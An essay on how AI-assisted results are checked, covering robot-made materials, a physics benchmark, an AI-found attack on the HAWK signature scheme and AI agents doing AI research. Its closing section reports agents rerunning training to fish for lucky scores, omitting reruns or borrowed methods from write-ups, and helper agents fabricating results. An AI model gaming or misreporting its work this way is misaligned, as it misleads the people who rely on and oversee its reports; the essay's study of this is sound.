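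### Why a good fit can be wrong

A program scores a fit by a total, such as the sum of the squared differences between the measured and calculated patterns. If the calculation misses a small peak 10 units high, the sum rises by 10² = 100. It rises by the same amount if the calculation gets the height of a 1,000-unit peak wrong by 1%. That error hardly matters, but the missing peak may show that the whole structure is wrong. A chemist can tell the two errors apart by looking at the plot, but not from the total.

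A less symmetrical structure can also fit the data better simply because it gives the program more parameters to adjust. And two structures can have almost identical X-ray patterns. The A-Lab's target Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ has tin and antimony atoms in fixed positions, but the two elements scatter X-rays almost equally, so the pattern barely changes if they swap places at random. Chemists reported the version with tin and antimony placed at random in the 1980s. The A-Lab's data fit a mixture of this known compound and some tin oxide, so a new material isn't needed to explain them.

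### What Leeman and colleagues found

Leeman and colleagues, seven chemists at Princeton and University College London, examined all 43 products. The A-Lab group had classed 36 as successes, meaning the target made up more than half of the sample by weight, and seven as partial successes. The chemists found at least one of four kinds of error in 35 of the 36 successes.

| Error | Successes affected | Example |
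|---|---|---|
| The fit is very poor and often misses strong peaks | 18 of 36 | KMn₃O₆, whose main peaks match a known compound with less potassium |
| The group fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 of 36 | Mg₃NiO₄, which the group fitted with the two metals mixed at random |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 of 36 | MgTi₂NiO₆, a known mineral structure in which magnesium and nickel share places |
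| The compound is the predicted one, but others had already reported it | 3 of 36 | MnAgO₂ |

The numbers add up to more than 36 because some samples had more than one error. Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the 43 products was a new material. They accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its targets as predicted, but other researchers had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

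The critics of the A-Lab results offered a known compound, or a mixture of known compounds, as a more likely explanation for most samples, but they did not prove what every sample was. Four of the fits were so poor that the critics didn't try to work out what the robots had made, and they said their own fits were not definitive. Still, the A-Lab group had claimed the discoveries, so it was up to the group to rule out known compounds.

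### The correction

The A-Lab group first replied that the system offered "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made", and that human chemists could then study the substance in more detail. Leeman and colleagues answered that the data contained no such proof.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, in 2026. They explained that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers had assessed the new analysis. They removed one compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data, leaving 40 successes. They confirmed 36 of these and called the other four inconclusive, so the result fell from 41 of 58 targets to 36 of 57. The phrase "novel materials" in the paper's title is now "inorganic materials".

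The two sides now agree that the paper is not a list of discoveries, but the group still counts 36 successes while its critics accept three. This is partly because they define success differently. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the correction counts partially disordered versions of a target as successes. For many targets, the order of the atoms was the only difference between the prediction and a known compound. A sample without that order has the right ingredients but may have different magnetic or electrical properties. Anyone who reads "36 of 57" as the share of predicted structures that the robots made will overestimate that share.

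### A stricter test of predicted materials

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 predicted metal compounds from three databases. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They fitted both ordered and disordered models to the X-ray patterns and looked for the extra peaks that only an ordered structure produces.

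Three compounds met this standard: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. After a week at 1,000 °C, each made up more than 90% of its sample by weight. Another compound, YCoSi₃, formed a previously undescribed structure, but not the one the databases predicted to be most stable. Ten targets formed disordered versions of the predicted structures. Most of the rest formed a mixture of other compounds. Failing this test doesn't show that a compound cannot exist, because another way of making it might work.

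Di Gianluca and colleagues also had trouble confirming that their targets were new. They had used the databases to screen out known compounds, but a more thorough literature search later found earlier reports of three targets. One of these, YSnCu, is in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, yet the Materials Project labels it "theoretical", so the label that the A-Lab group relied on is sometimes wrong. The Florida group also found a 1974 paper that lists the composition YCoSi₃ without describing its structure. Similarly, a generative AI model proposed TaCr₂O₆ as a new material, although chemists had made a disordered form of it in 1971.

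Some of these failures were predictable. The group used a model that estimates, from the chemical formula alone, how likely a compound's atoms are to share places at random. The estimate was above 50% for nine of the ten targets that turned out to be disordered, and about 20% for the three new compounds. A robotic laboratory could use such a filter before making anything, though it would wrongly reject some compounds that do form ordered crystals.

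Designers of other automated laboratories have reduced the risk of misidentification by combining instruments. *Generative design of inorganic materials* describes mobile robots that use one instrument to see how the atoms in a molecule are connected and another to weigh the molecules. A wrong identification would have to fit both sets of data to go unnoticed. A laboratory can also aim for a property that it measures directly, since an error about the material's structure would not change that measurement. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a system called Rainbow, which carried out 3,648 syntheses of tiny light-emitting crystals to improve their efficiency and the purity of their colour.

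### An exam in theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists can check many results by calculating them again. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some details so that nobody could look up or guess the answer. One problem is based on a paper about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, but requires a similar result in four dimensions. Suvrat Raju, who co-wrote that paper, needed about a day to redo the calculation.

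Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers. Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so the prompts included values for the quantities involved and required numerical answers. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, answered 49 of the 50 correctly, at an average cost of $2.33. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 answered 46 correctly. Without web access, each model answered 46 correctly.

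Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of the disputed answers from Astra proved right.

### When the answer key is wrong

An examiner can treat a reference answer as the truth only if it is much more reliable than the answers it is used to mark. Suppose experts write reference answers to 1,000 problems and get 60 wrong, while a model gets 20 different problems wrong. The two will disagree on 80 problems, and the model will be right on 60 of them. An examiner who trusts the reference answers will put the model's error rate at 8%, when it is really 2%. When the answers differ, someone who knows the subject therefore has to find out who made the mistake. Chandra and colleagues went back to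 the contributors because hardly any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

An expert and a model are unlikely to reach the same long decimal through separate mistakes. But both may have used a formula from the same published paper, and an error in it would affect both answers. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their own problems. In this test, a disagreement prompted the second look, so an error that Astra and the expert shared would have gone unnoticed.

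An answer can also be correct for a different question. One prompt asks for a series that adds up to π but doesn't give a value for the parameter N. The answer key accepts the answers for N = 1 and N = 2 because the models chose those values. A person would have to check an answer for N = 3, which is also a reasonable choice. On another problem, Opus took its starting data from a related paper instead of the prompt.

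The problem that Astra failed has no single right answer. The task is to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The contributor's equation contains an unusual kind of derivative and depends on the curve's value one unit of time earlier. Other equations might also fit, so the examiners would accept any that matched the curve closely. None of the five models they tested found one.

Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach a calculation with a definite answer only late in their research. Before that, someone has to build a theory and decide which questions to use it to answer. An error in this earlier work is harder to catch by comparing numbers.

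### A disputed step in *Physics Letters B*

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, made a claim of this more basic kind in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), which passed peer review at *Physics Letters B*. He argues that certain changes to quantum mechanics conflict with relativity. In the acknowledgements, he writes that he used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, mainly to check results, format the paper and explore related work, and that he checked everything himself and takes full responsibility.

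Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, so a combination of two states evolves into the same combination of what each would become on its own. Some physicists have proposed adding a nonlinear term that depends on the system's current state. Relativity limits what they can add, because observers moving differently can disagree about which of two distant events came first if light could not have travelled between them. A theory that respects relativity must therefore give the same predictions whichever region we update first.

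Let A and B stand for measurable quantities in two such regions. In quantum mechanics these are operators, and the order in which we apply operators can matter. Hsu considers a simple nonlinear term in which each point responds only to the average value of a quantity at that point. He shows that the theory passes the test if AB = BA.

The disputed step comes next, in a section on how this condition breaks down. Hsu argues that even if AB = BA at the start, it need not stay true, because the nonlinear evolution differs for each state. He concludes that the theory fails the test after all.

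About three months after Hsu posted the paper, Lajos Diósi of the Wigner Research Center in Budapest published a rebuttal, *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026), which argues that the condition still holds.

1. Write U for the operator that carries a given state forward in time. It depends on the state, but once we have fixed the state it is an ordinary "unitary" operator. This means that it has a partner, U†, that undoes it, so U†U = 1.
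2. If the quantities evolve in the same way, A becomes UAU† and B becomes UBU†.
3. Applying one after the other gives UAU†UBU† = UABU†. In the opposite order we get UBAU†.
4. These are equal because AB = BA at the start, so the condition still holds.

Hsu rejects step 2 because no single U works for every state. Diósi replies that the quantities don't need to evolve with U. In the interaction picture, the standard formulation of the theory, they follow the simpler linear equations for fields that don't interact, which are the same for every state. AB = BA then stays true, and Hsu's own calculation shows that the theory passes the test.

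Diósi has the better argument about this example. Hsu showed only that his setup did not guarantee AB = BA, not that the equality fails, and the interaction picture does guarantee it. But Diósi's proof covers only terms that depend on the state at the same point. Hsu's calculations for his two other examples, in which what happens at a point depends on distant regions or on events in its past, do not rely on the disputed step.

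A physics student could follow the four lines of algebra, but it takes a specialist to see that Hsu had mixed two ways of describing how a quantum system changes, and to check the earlier work he relied on. Nicolas Gisin had shown in 1990 that nonlinear theories can allow signals faster than light when two systems are already entangled. Diósi agrees that this violates causality, but thinks Hsu was wrong to infer that the predictions depend on which region we update first. Hsu does not say which steps he asked the AI models to check, so we can't tell whether they missed this problem.

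### What each check can catch

Trying a special case with a known answer is often the check that takes the least work. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) list these limiting cases, conservation laws and code that others can run among the strong checks available to physicists. Checks that take little work matter more as output grows. Nee and colleagues found that listings in the physics sections of the preprint site arXiv rose by 16.5% between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, and by 30.2% in quantum physics.

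Diósi challenged Hsu by testing a limiting case. He removed the nonlinear term, which should leave ordinary quantum mechanics, and let both the state and the measurable quantities evolve as he understood Hsu to propose. The average value of every quantity then stayed constant. Real systems change, so something was wrong with the setup.

Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. In relativity, for example, the kinetic energy of a slow-moving object is very close to ½mv², and the next term is ⅜mv⁴/c², where c is the speed of light. Someone who wrote ⅝ instead of ⅜ would still get ½mv² in the low-speed limit. At 1% of the speed of light, the correct second term is less than 0.01% of the first, so a rough numerical comparison would also miss the error.

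An independent derivation is more likely to reveal a mistake of this kind. Astra can now do a research calculation for a few dollars, so physicists can afford many more second derivations. These should take a different route from the original, because repeating Hsu's steps would probably have led to the same conclusion. Diósi found the problem by starting from the interaction picture. He also compared the result with semiclassical gravity, an existing theory in which gravity responds to the average behaviour of quantum matter. That theory contains a nonlinear term of this kind, and he argues that it could not be consistent with relativity if Hsu were right.

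Exact replication has the same weakness. If the A-Lab had made its Mg₃NiO₄ again and analysed it with the same program, it would probably have misidentified the sample again. A different measurement is a better test. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring which elements a sample contains as well as its structure, though for a mixture of compounds the elemental measurement gives only an average. Neutron beams can sometimes distinguish atoms that look alike under X-rays. If chemists can grow a single crystal, they can usually determine its structure with X-rays more reliably than they could from a powder.

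Raw data let other specialists test rival explanations without repeating the experiment. Leeman and colleagues worked from the plots the A-Lab group had published. Their software had trouble reading the green dots that marked the measurements, so they rebuilt each pattern by adding the difference curve to the calculated curve. They could then fit known compounds to the patterns without handling the samples, though less precisely than with the original files.

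Even complete raw data cannot answer a question if nobody made the relevant measurement. The ordered and disordered versions of the target MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ differ mainly by a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's measurements started at 10°, so they could not show whether the peak was there.

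## Cryptography and software: claims that can be run, proved or withheld

A cryptographer who claims to have broken a code can sometimes prove it in an afternoon by producing the secret key, whereas chemists argued for more than two years about what the A-Lab had made. But many attacks are too slow to run, so other specialists have to check the argument that they would work. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't give outsiders a key or an argument to check.

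### Why some attacks are easy to check

Cryptography often relies on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to check. Digital signatures use the same idea. The signer signs a message with a secret key, and anyone else can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it.

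To test a claimed attack on such a scheme, we can create a new pair of keys and give the attacker only the public one. If the attacker returns a key that signs a message of our choice, and the ordinary software accepts the signature, we know the attack works without having to understand it.

This test works only for attacks that can be run to completion. A new method might cut the work of finding a key from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸. It would be more than four trillion times faster, but a computer doing a billion billion operations per second would still need about ten million years. Such a result matters to cryptographers because it reduces the safety margin. Since the attack would take too long to run, they have to check the mathematics and the estimated work for each step.

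Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one result of each kind, both found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. The first is an attack on the signature scheme HAWK, and it can be run against a small version of the scheme. The second is an attack on a weakened form of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere, that scrambles data in 7 rounds instead of the standard 10. This attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of messages the attacker chooses, which our imaginary computer would take more than a million years to produce.

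The model found the AES method in a week. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. Anthropic estimates that the method is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack. If the analysis had missed something that makes the method 1,000 times slower, the improvement would disappear, and no experiment would reveal the mistake. The day after the release, the cryptographer Matthew Green similarly wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that it was unclear how real the speed-up was. He added that a Lean proof could help, but experts would still have to check that its formal statement was the right one.

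### What HAWK was

A large quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes in use today. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for more "post-quantum" schemes, which run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. One candidate, HAWK, offered small keys and fast signing. Its designers included Léo Ducas of Leiden University. HAWK passed two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third round in May 2026.

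HAWK hides a regular grid of points, called a lattice. We can describe an ordinary square grid with two arrows, one going 2 across and 1 up and the other going 1 across and 1 up, because combining them reaches every point. Suppose we publish only the arrows' squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their dot product, 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which depends on the angle between them. An attacker has to find combinations of the arrows that form the sides of a square. The first arrow minus the second has squared length 5 − 2 × 3 + 2 = 1, so it is one side, and twice the second minus the first is the other. This takes a minute with two arrows, but the smallest version of HAWK has 512. With that many, the short combinations are very hard to find, though checking them is still simple arithmetic.

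### How researchers confirmed the attack

One Anthropic researcher worked with Mythos Preview on the attack on HAWK, mostly giving organisational help. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea too early, but another found a way to use it. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

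In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) report that the attack uses a symmetry of HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. They recovered secret keys for two public keys they had generated with the designers' software. Each recovery took a few hours on one server. Two runs on the same public key produced different but mathematically equivalent secret keys, and the designers' software accepted signatures from both. Straznickas and Weis released their program, so others can repeat the test.

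These keys belonged to HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a practice target. For the two full-size versions, the estimated number of operations needed to find a key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Nobody can run either attack, so those figures depend on a proof and a standard model of how much computation an attack needs.

The program doesn't directly test the proof either, because it replaces some of the proven steps with faster methods that usually work, as Straznickas and Weis explain. A successful run shows that HAWK-256 is weak, but someone has to read the proof to judge the larger versions. The HAWK team reviewed the work, and a separate script confirmed several of the proof's intermediate claims on small examples.

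### Why two years of review missed it

Cryptographers had come close. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that anyone who knew a new symmetry of this kind could halve HAWK's security in bits (the exponent in a number like 2¹⁵⁰), but not how to find one. Van Gent later said that only "one modest step" had been missing (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). Ducas recalled three or four earlier attacks that nearly worked.

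The two years of review were also less thorough than they sound, because few people specialise in the problem HAWK relied on. NIST had recognised this risk. A message in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a thread on its public forum, quotes the agency as wanting a more complete understanding of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions". Green thought the attack combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, without inventing new mathematics. A model that can keep trying known tools for 60 hours is well suited to such work.

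Other researchers reached related results at about the same time. According to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), which works for a security company, a draft by another researcher, dated 17 July, described a weaker attack found by a different method using GPT-5.6. Leiden University reports that later in the week of the announcement, a human reached results similar to Claude's.

Anthropic announced the attack on NIST's mailing list on 28 July. A cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. Anthropic had sent the designers the attack in June, so they had done some of their checking before the announcement. Larger keys could have restored HAWK's security but would have removed its main advantage over its competitors.

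People on the mailing list worried about what would happen when many more such claims arrived. Some asked that AI-assisted attacks come with a machine-checkable proof or a demonstration on a smaller target. One wanted agreed rules for judging the claims, because nobody can afford to run their own AI checker on each one.

### Two attacks that needed a quantum computer

Nobody can demonstrate an attack that needs a machine that doesn't exist. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, which claimed a fast quantum method for learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations when each right-hand side is slightly wrong. School algebra solves exact equations, but small random errors make the problem very hard when there are hundreds of unknowns. NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on the difficulty of a structured version of this problem. Chen's method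 did not break those standards, but cryptographers feared that an improved version might.

Chen's algorithm transforms a quantum state in nine steps. The paper describes the state after each one, so readers could check the calculation step by step. Eight days after the paper appeared, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step, which was supposed to extract equations about the secret. Chen thanked them in a note on the paper and said that the error had no fix Chen knew of. The error invalidated the claimed algorithm, and it was found without anyone running any of the steps.

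Cryptographers had a similar claim to check in August 2026, when Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services said he had found a quantum algorithm for a related problem. Specialists took him seriously because an algorithm he published in 1994 had helped to inspire the best-known quantum attack on today's cryptography. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how they checked the draft together in an online chat that included Simon.

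They first found gaps in the proof. One lemma substituted a quantity that can never be negative for a sum whose terms can cancel. That sum can be negative, as 3 − 5 is, and a negative value could mean that the algorithm returns the wrong answer every time. The proof did not account for this case. Daniel Apon then posted a one-page counterexample to another lemma.

An algorithm whose proof has a gap may still work, and someone may find a better proof. On 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry ruled this out for Simon's algorithm by showing that it discards too much information to be both correct and fast. They released Lean code with their result. Simon's draft had cited a personal communication from Ragavan to support one of its claims.

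Both claims failed within about ten days because specialists could read a full paper. The two cases may make open checking look more effective than it usually is, since few claims attract so many experts at once.

### The December 2026 announcement

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). One of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA also called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the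 Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

In *Confused by warnings?*, Kobie (2026) took this to mean that the NSA disagreed with the rest of the government. Both statements can be true, because an opponent can record encrypted military messages now and read them years later. A weakness may therefore be serious for military networks long before it affects anyone's online banking.

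The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He saw no immediate threat and kept the British deadline for the most important systems at the end of 2030.

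Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptographic mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted officials on what to disclose. The companies did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

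Only the companies and officials with access to the details could check the discoveries. Everyone else had to trust them on several points:

- the weaknesses are real;
- attackers cannot yet use them against the public;
- NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them;
- the two companies found them independently.

The last point would be useful evidence if both companies had found the same weakness, since two separate teams are less likely to make the same mistake. But it is unclear from the statement whether the weakness was the same. Whitehouse's confirmation adds some evidence, because his agency employs specialists and has its own reputation to protect. However, he did not explain how the agency confirmed the discovery, so it may have relied largely on the NSA's analysis.

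Academic cryptographers could only guess. Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London, one of HAWK's designers, set out three possibilities in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Someone might have found a new attack for ordinary computers, a more efficient attack for quantum computers, or a better way to correct a quantum computer's errors. The first would be much more urgent. He said that nothing public made any of them more or less likely. Two days later, the companies narrowed the possibilities by saying in a statement that the weaknesses were in the mathematics, but they didn't reveal whether an attack needs a quantum computer.

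### Is it right to withhold the method?

Replacing weak algorithms across the internet takes years, and attackers could use a published method in the meantime. That is a strong reason for secrecy. With HAWK, Anthropic could publish everything because nobody was using the scheme.

But secrecy may not last long. Anthropic sent its attack on HAWK to the designers privately in June, and by 17 July another researcher had found a weaker attack with a different company's model. According to the joint statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. The companies are therefore giving defenders more time, and the benefit depends on how quickly they use it.

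Outsiders also lose the chance to correct mistakes. A false alarm would do limited harm here, because governments already wanted organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography. Underestimating the weakness would be more dangerous, because if it also affected the new standards, organisations would be hurrying from one weak system to another. After the HAWK announcement, anyone could read the argument that a related scheme, Falcon, was safe from the attack. The companies say the December discoveries don't affect the new standards because those rely on different mathematics, but the public cannot test that explanation.

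The companies could prove some of this without publishing the method. An outsider could supply a new public key and ask for the matching secret key, though this would reveal which algorithm is weak and wouldn't work for an attack that is too slow to run. The companies could also give more outside cryptographers confidential access, as AI companies have begun to do with evaluators of their models.

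Withholding the method is reasonable while so many systems remain exposed. The joint statement gives no date for publication, which is harder to defend. Until specialists can read the work, the public has good reason to follow the advice but little basis for judging the discoveries.

### What a proof about software covers

Software developers can check a program by writing a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, and proving that the program meets it. Such formal proofs used to be rare because they took so much work. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the central part of an operating system.

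On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and its partner company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, also describes bugs that Claude found and patched before completing some of the proofs. Those proofs cover the patched code, so they give no assurance to anyone still running the old version.

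One proof can cover every possible input, even when there are too many to test. A 100-byte input, for example, can take about 10²⁴⁰ values. A proof assistant's kernel can check the proof, but people still need to read the specification.

One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, a family of processors with an openly published design, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A memory error occurs when, for example, a program has a list of ten items and tries to read an eleventh. Attackers often exploit such errors to take control of a computer. The proof does not cover other programs, multithreaded use, larger inputs or other kinds of error.

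- **Single-threaded:** the test programs do one thing at a time. Two tasks that change the same piece of memory at once could cause an error that the proof doesn't cover.
- **Test programs:** another program might call the library's functions in a different order or give them invalid data.
- **Memory error:** the code could still give a wrong answer, reveal a password or run forever.
- **Up to a set size:** a larger input might cause a failure.

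None of this makes the proof wrong. It becomes misleading only if someone shortens the result to "this library is safe".

Writing a stronger specification is difficult because people have to think of everything they want. Suppose we ask for a sorting program whose output is in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so we must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Sorting is easy to specify fully, but few people could write down everything a web browser should do. A proof assistant that catches errors in a proof still can't add a requirement that its users forgot.

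Cryptographic software needs assurance both that the program implements its scheme correctly and that the scheme itself is secure. A program with no memory errors could still accept every signature, including forged ones. Proving that the program follows the signature scheme's published rules exactly would rule this out. But a perfect implementation of HAWK-256 would still be open to Claude's attack, because the weakness is in the scheme. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December are also in the mathematics, so proving that a program implements an affected algorithm correctly would not make it secure.

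## AI research done by AI: judging results about AI systems themselves

AI systems also do research on AI, including on whether AI systems are safe. Much of this work consists of computer experiments that anyone with the same code, data and hardware could rerun, but outsiders rarely have all three. In two tests in 2026, researchers gave AI agents whole research projects and then reviewed the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but their conclusions were weak in one test and misleading in the other.

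### Why outsiders can rarely repeat the work

Anyone can test a secret key in seconds, but testing a new training method requires training models with and without it, several times each, because scores vary from run to run. The research group Epoch AI gave each AI model in its test 3,000 hours of processor time to find a better method for post-training, a stage that comes after a model's main training and usually costs much less.

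Companies also keep their training data, their code and their newest models secret. Nobody outside Anthropic can retrain Claude to check a claim about its training, whereas physicists can argue in public about four lines of Hsu's algebra. Even public models may be unsuitable for testing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

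Some important claims have no agreed test. A claim that a method generalises covers models and data that nobody has tried yet, and a claim that a model is safe covers everything people will ask it to do. A model that fails 0.3% of the time would still pass 1,000 safety tests in a row about once in 20 attempts (0.997 to the power 1,000 is about 0.05). At a million uses a day, it would fail about 3,000 times a day. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

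Peer review is a weak check in this field. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. For example, if each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100 but only 12 are accepted by both, they disagree on 24 papers, and each rejects half of those the other accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

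Some developers use AI reviewers instead. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but judged them below the standard of a main conference and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody had compared these reviewers' judgments with human decisions, so their marks are hard to interpret.

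### Two papers graded by people who knew the question

To find graders who could judge a paper in depth, Kirgis and colleagues recruited two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public. They gave an AI agent the central question from each paper, and the agent could not look up the answer because the papers were unpublished. Each team had spent months on its question, and it graded the agent's paper as if reviewing for a conference.

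One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to design a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector should warn when new data differ too much from the data the model was prepared for, as when a model that predicts loan defaults is first used during a recession.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, further credit for processors, and access to the web. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. When asked beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

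The authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1 on a scale from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept"). David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the personas paper, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied, and it used a small set of training data with little justification. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected to the detector paper's main conclusion, that no signal from inside the model could work, because the agent had only tried a few and found that none of them worked.

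The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small experiments that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have meant rejection without review.

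Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later found. In its last report on the detector paper, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that every approach would fail. But the reviewer listed the worst faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Another AI review tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

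Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Showing that AI reviewers can recognise bad research would require testing the same reviewers on good papers too.

The test also covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The team disclosed that some of its core members doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Such bias could lower a score, but it doesn't explain why an agent would generalise from six statistics to all possible ones. A repeat of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, had most of the same faults. This agent did find a data set with a real-world change in it, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing.

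Kirgis and colleagues checked the code and logs and found no sign that either main agent had hidden or misrepresented an experiment to improve its paper. Their helper agents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agents, which had been told to double-check, caught every case.

### How two models made a useless method look good

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, a number to improve. Each tried to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper.

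On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But the method made training much slower, so comparing scores after an equal number of training steps gave it more time. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

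Both models had reported better results than these. When they could not make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Suppose a method has no effect, and its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. An author who compares that run with the old method's average will report a 1.5-point improvement, and every number in the paper will be accurate. For a fair comparison, the author would have to average all ten runs or give the old method ten chances too.

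Epoch AI's researchers found the problem by comparing the write-ups with the transcripts, which record what each model wrote and did while it worked. The transcripts show that both models recognised that reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved during its training.

Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so they could try to reproduce the method from memory. They still did not match SDPO, and their write-ups had similar problems.

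| Model | What its write-up conveyed | What Epoch AI found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A new method that improves scores; no mention of reruns | Reruns had raised the scores, and the method drew on earlier work |
| Fable 5 | A new method that improves scores; a passing mention of reruns, for some measures only | The method did not help, and the model had rerun training to get lucky results |
| GPT-6 Astra | A method of its own; no mention of SDPO | The model had searched the code for "SDPO" and partly rebuilt it |
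| Fable 5.1 | One substantive change as the main new idea | The change contributed little to the score |

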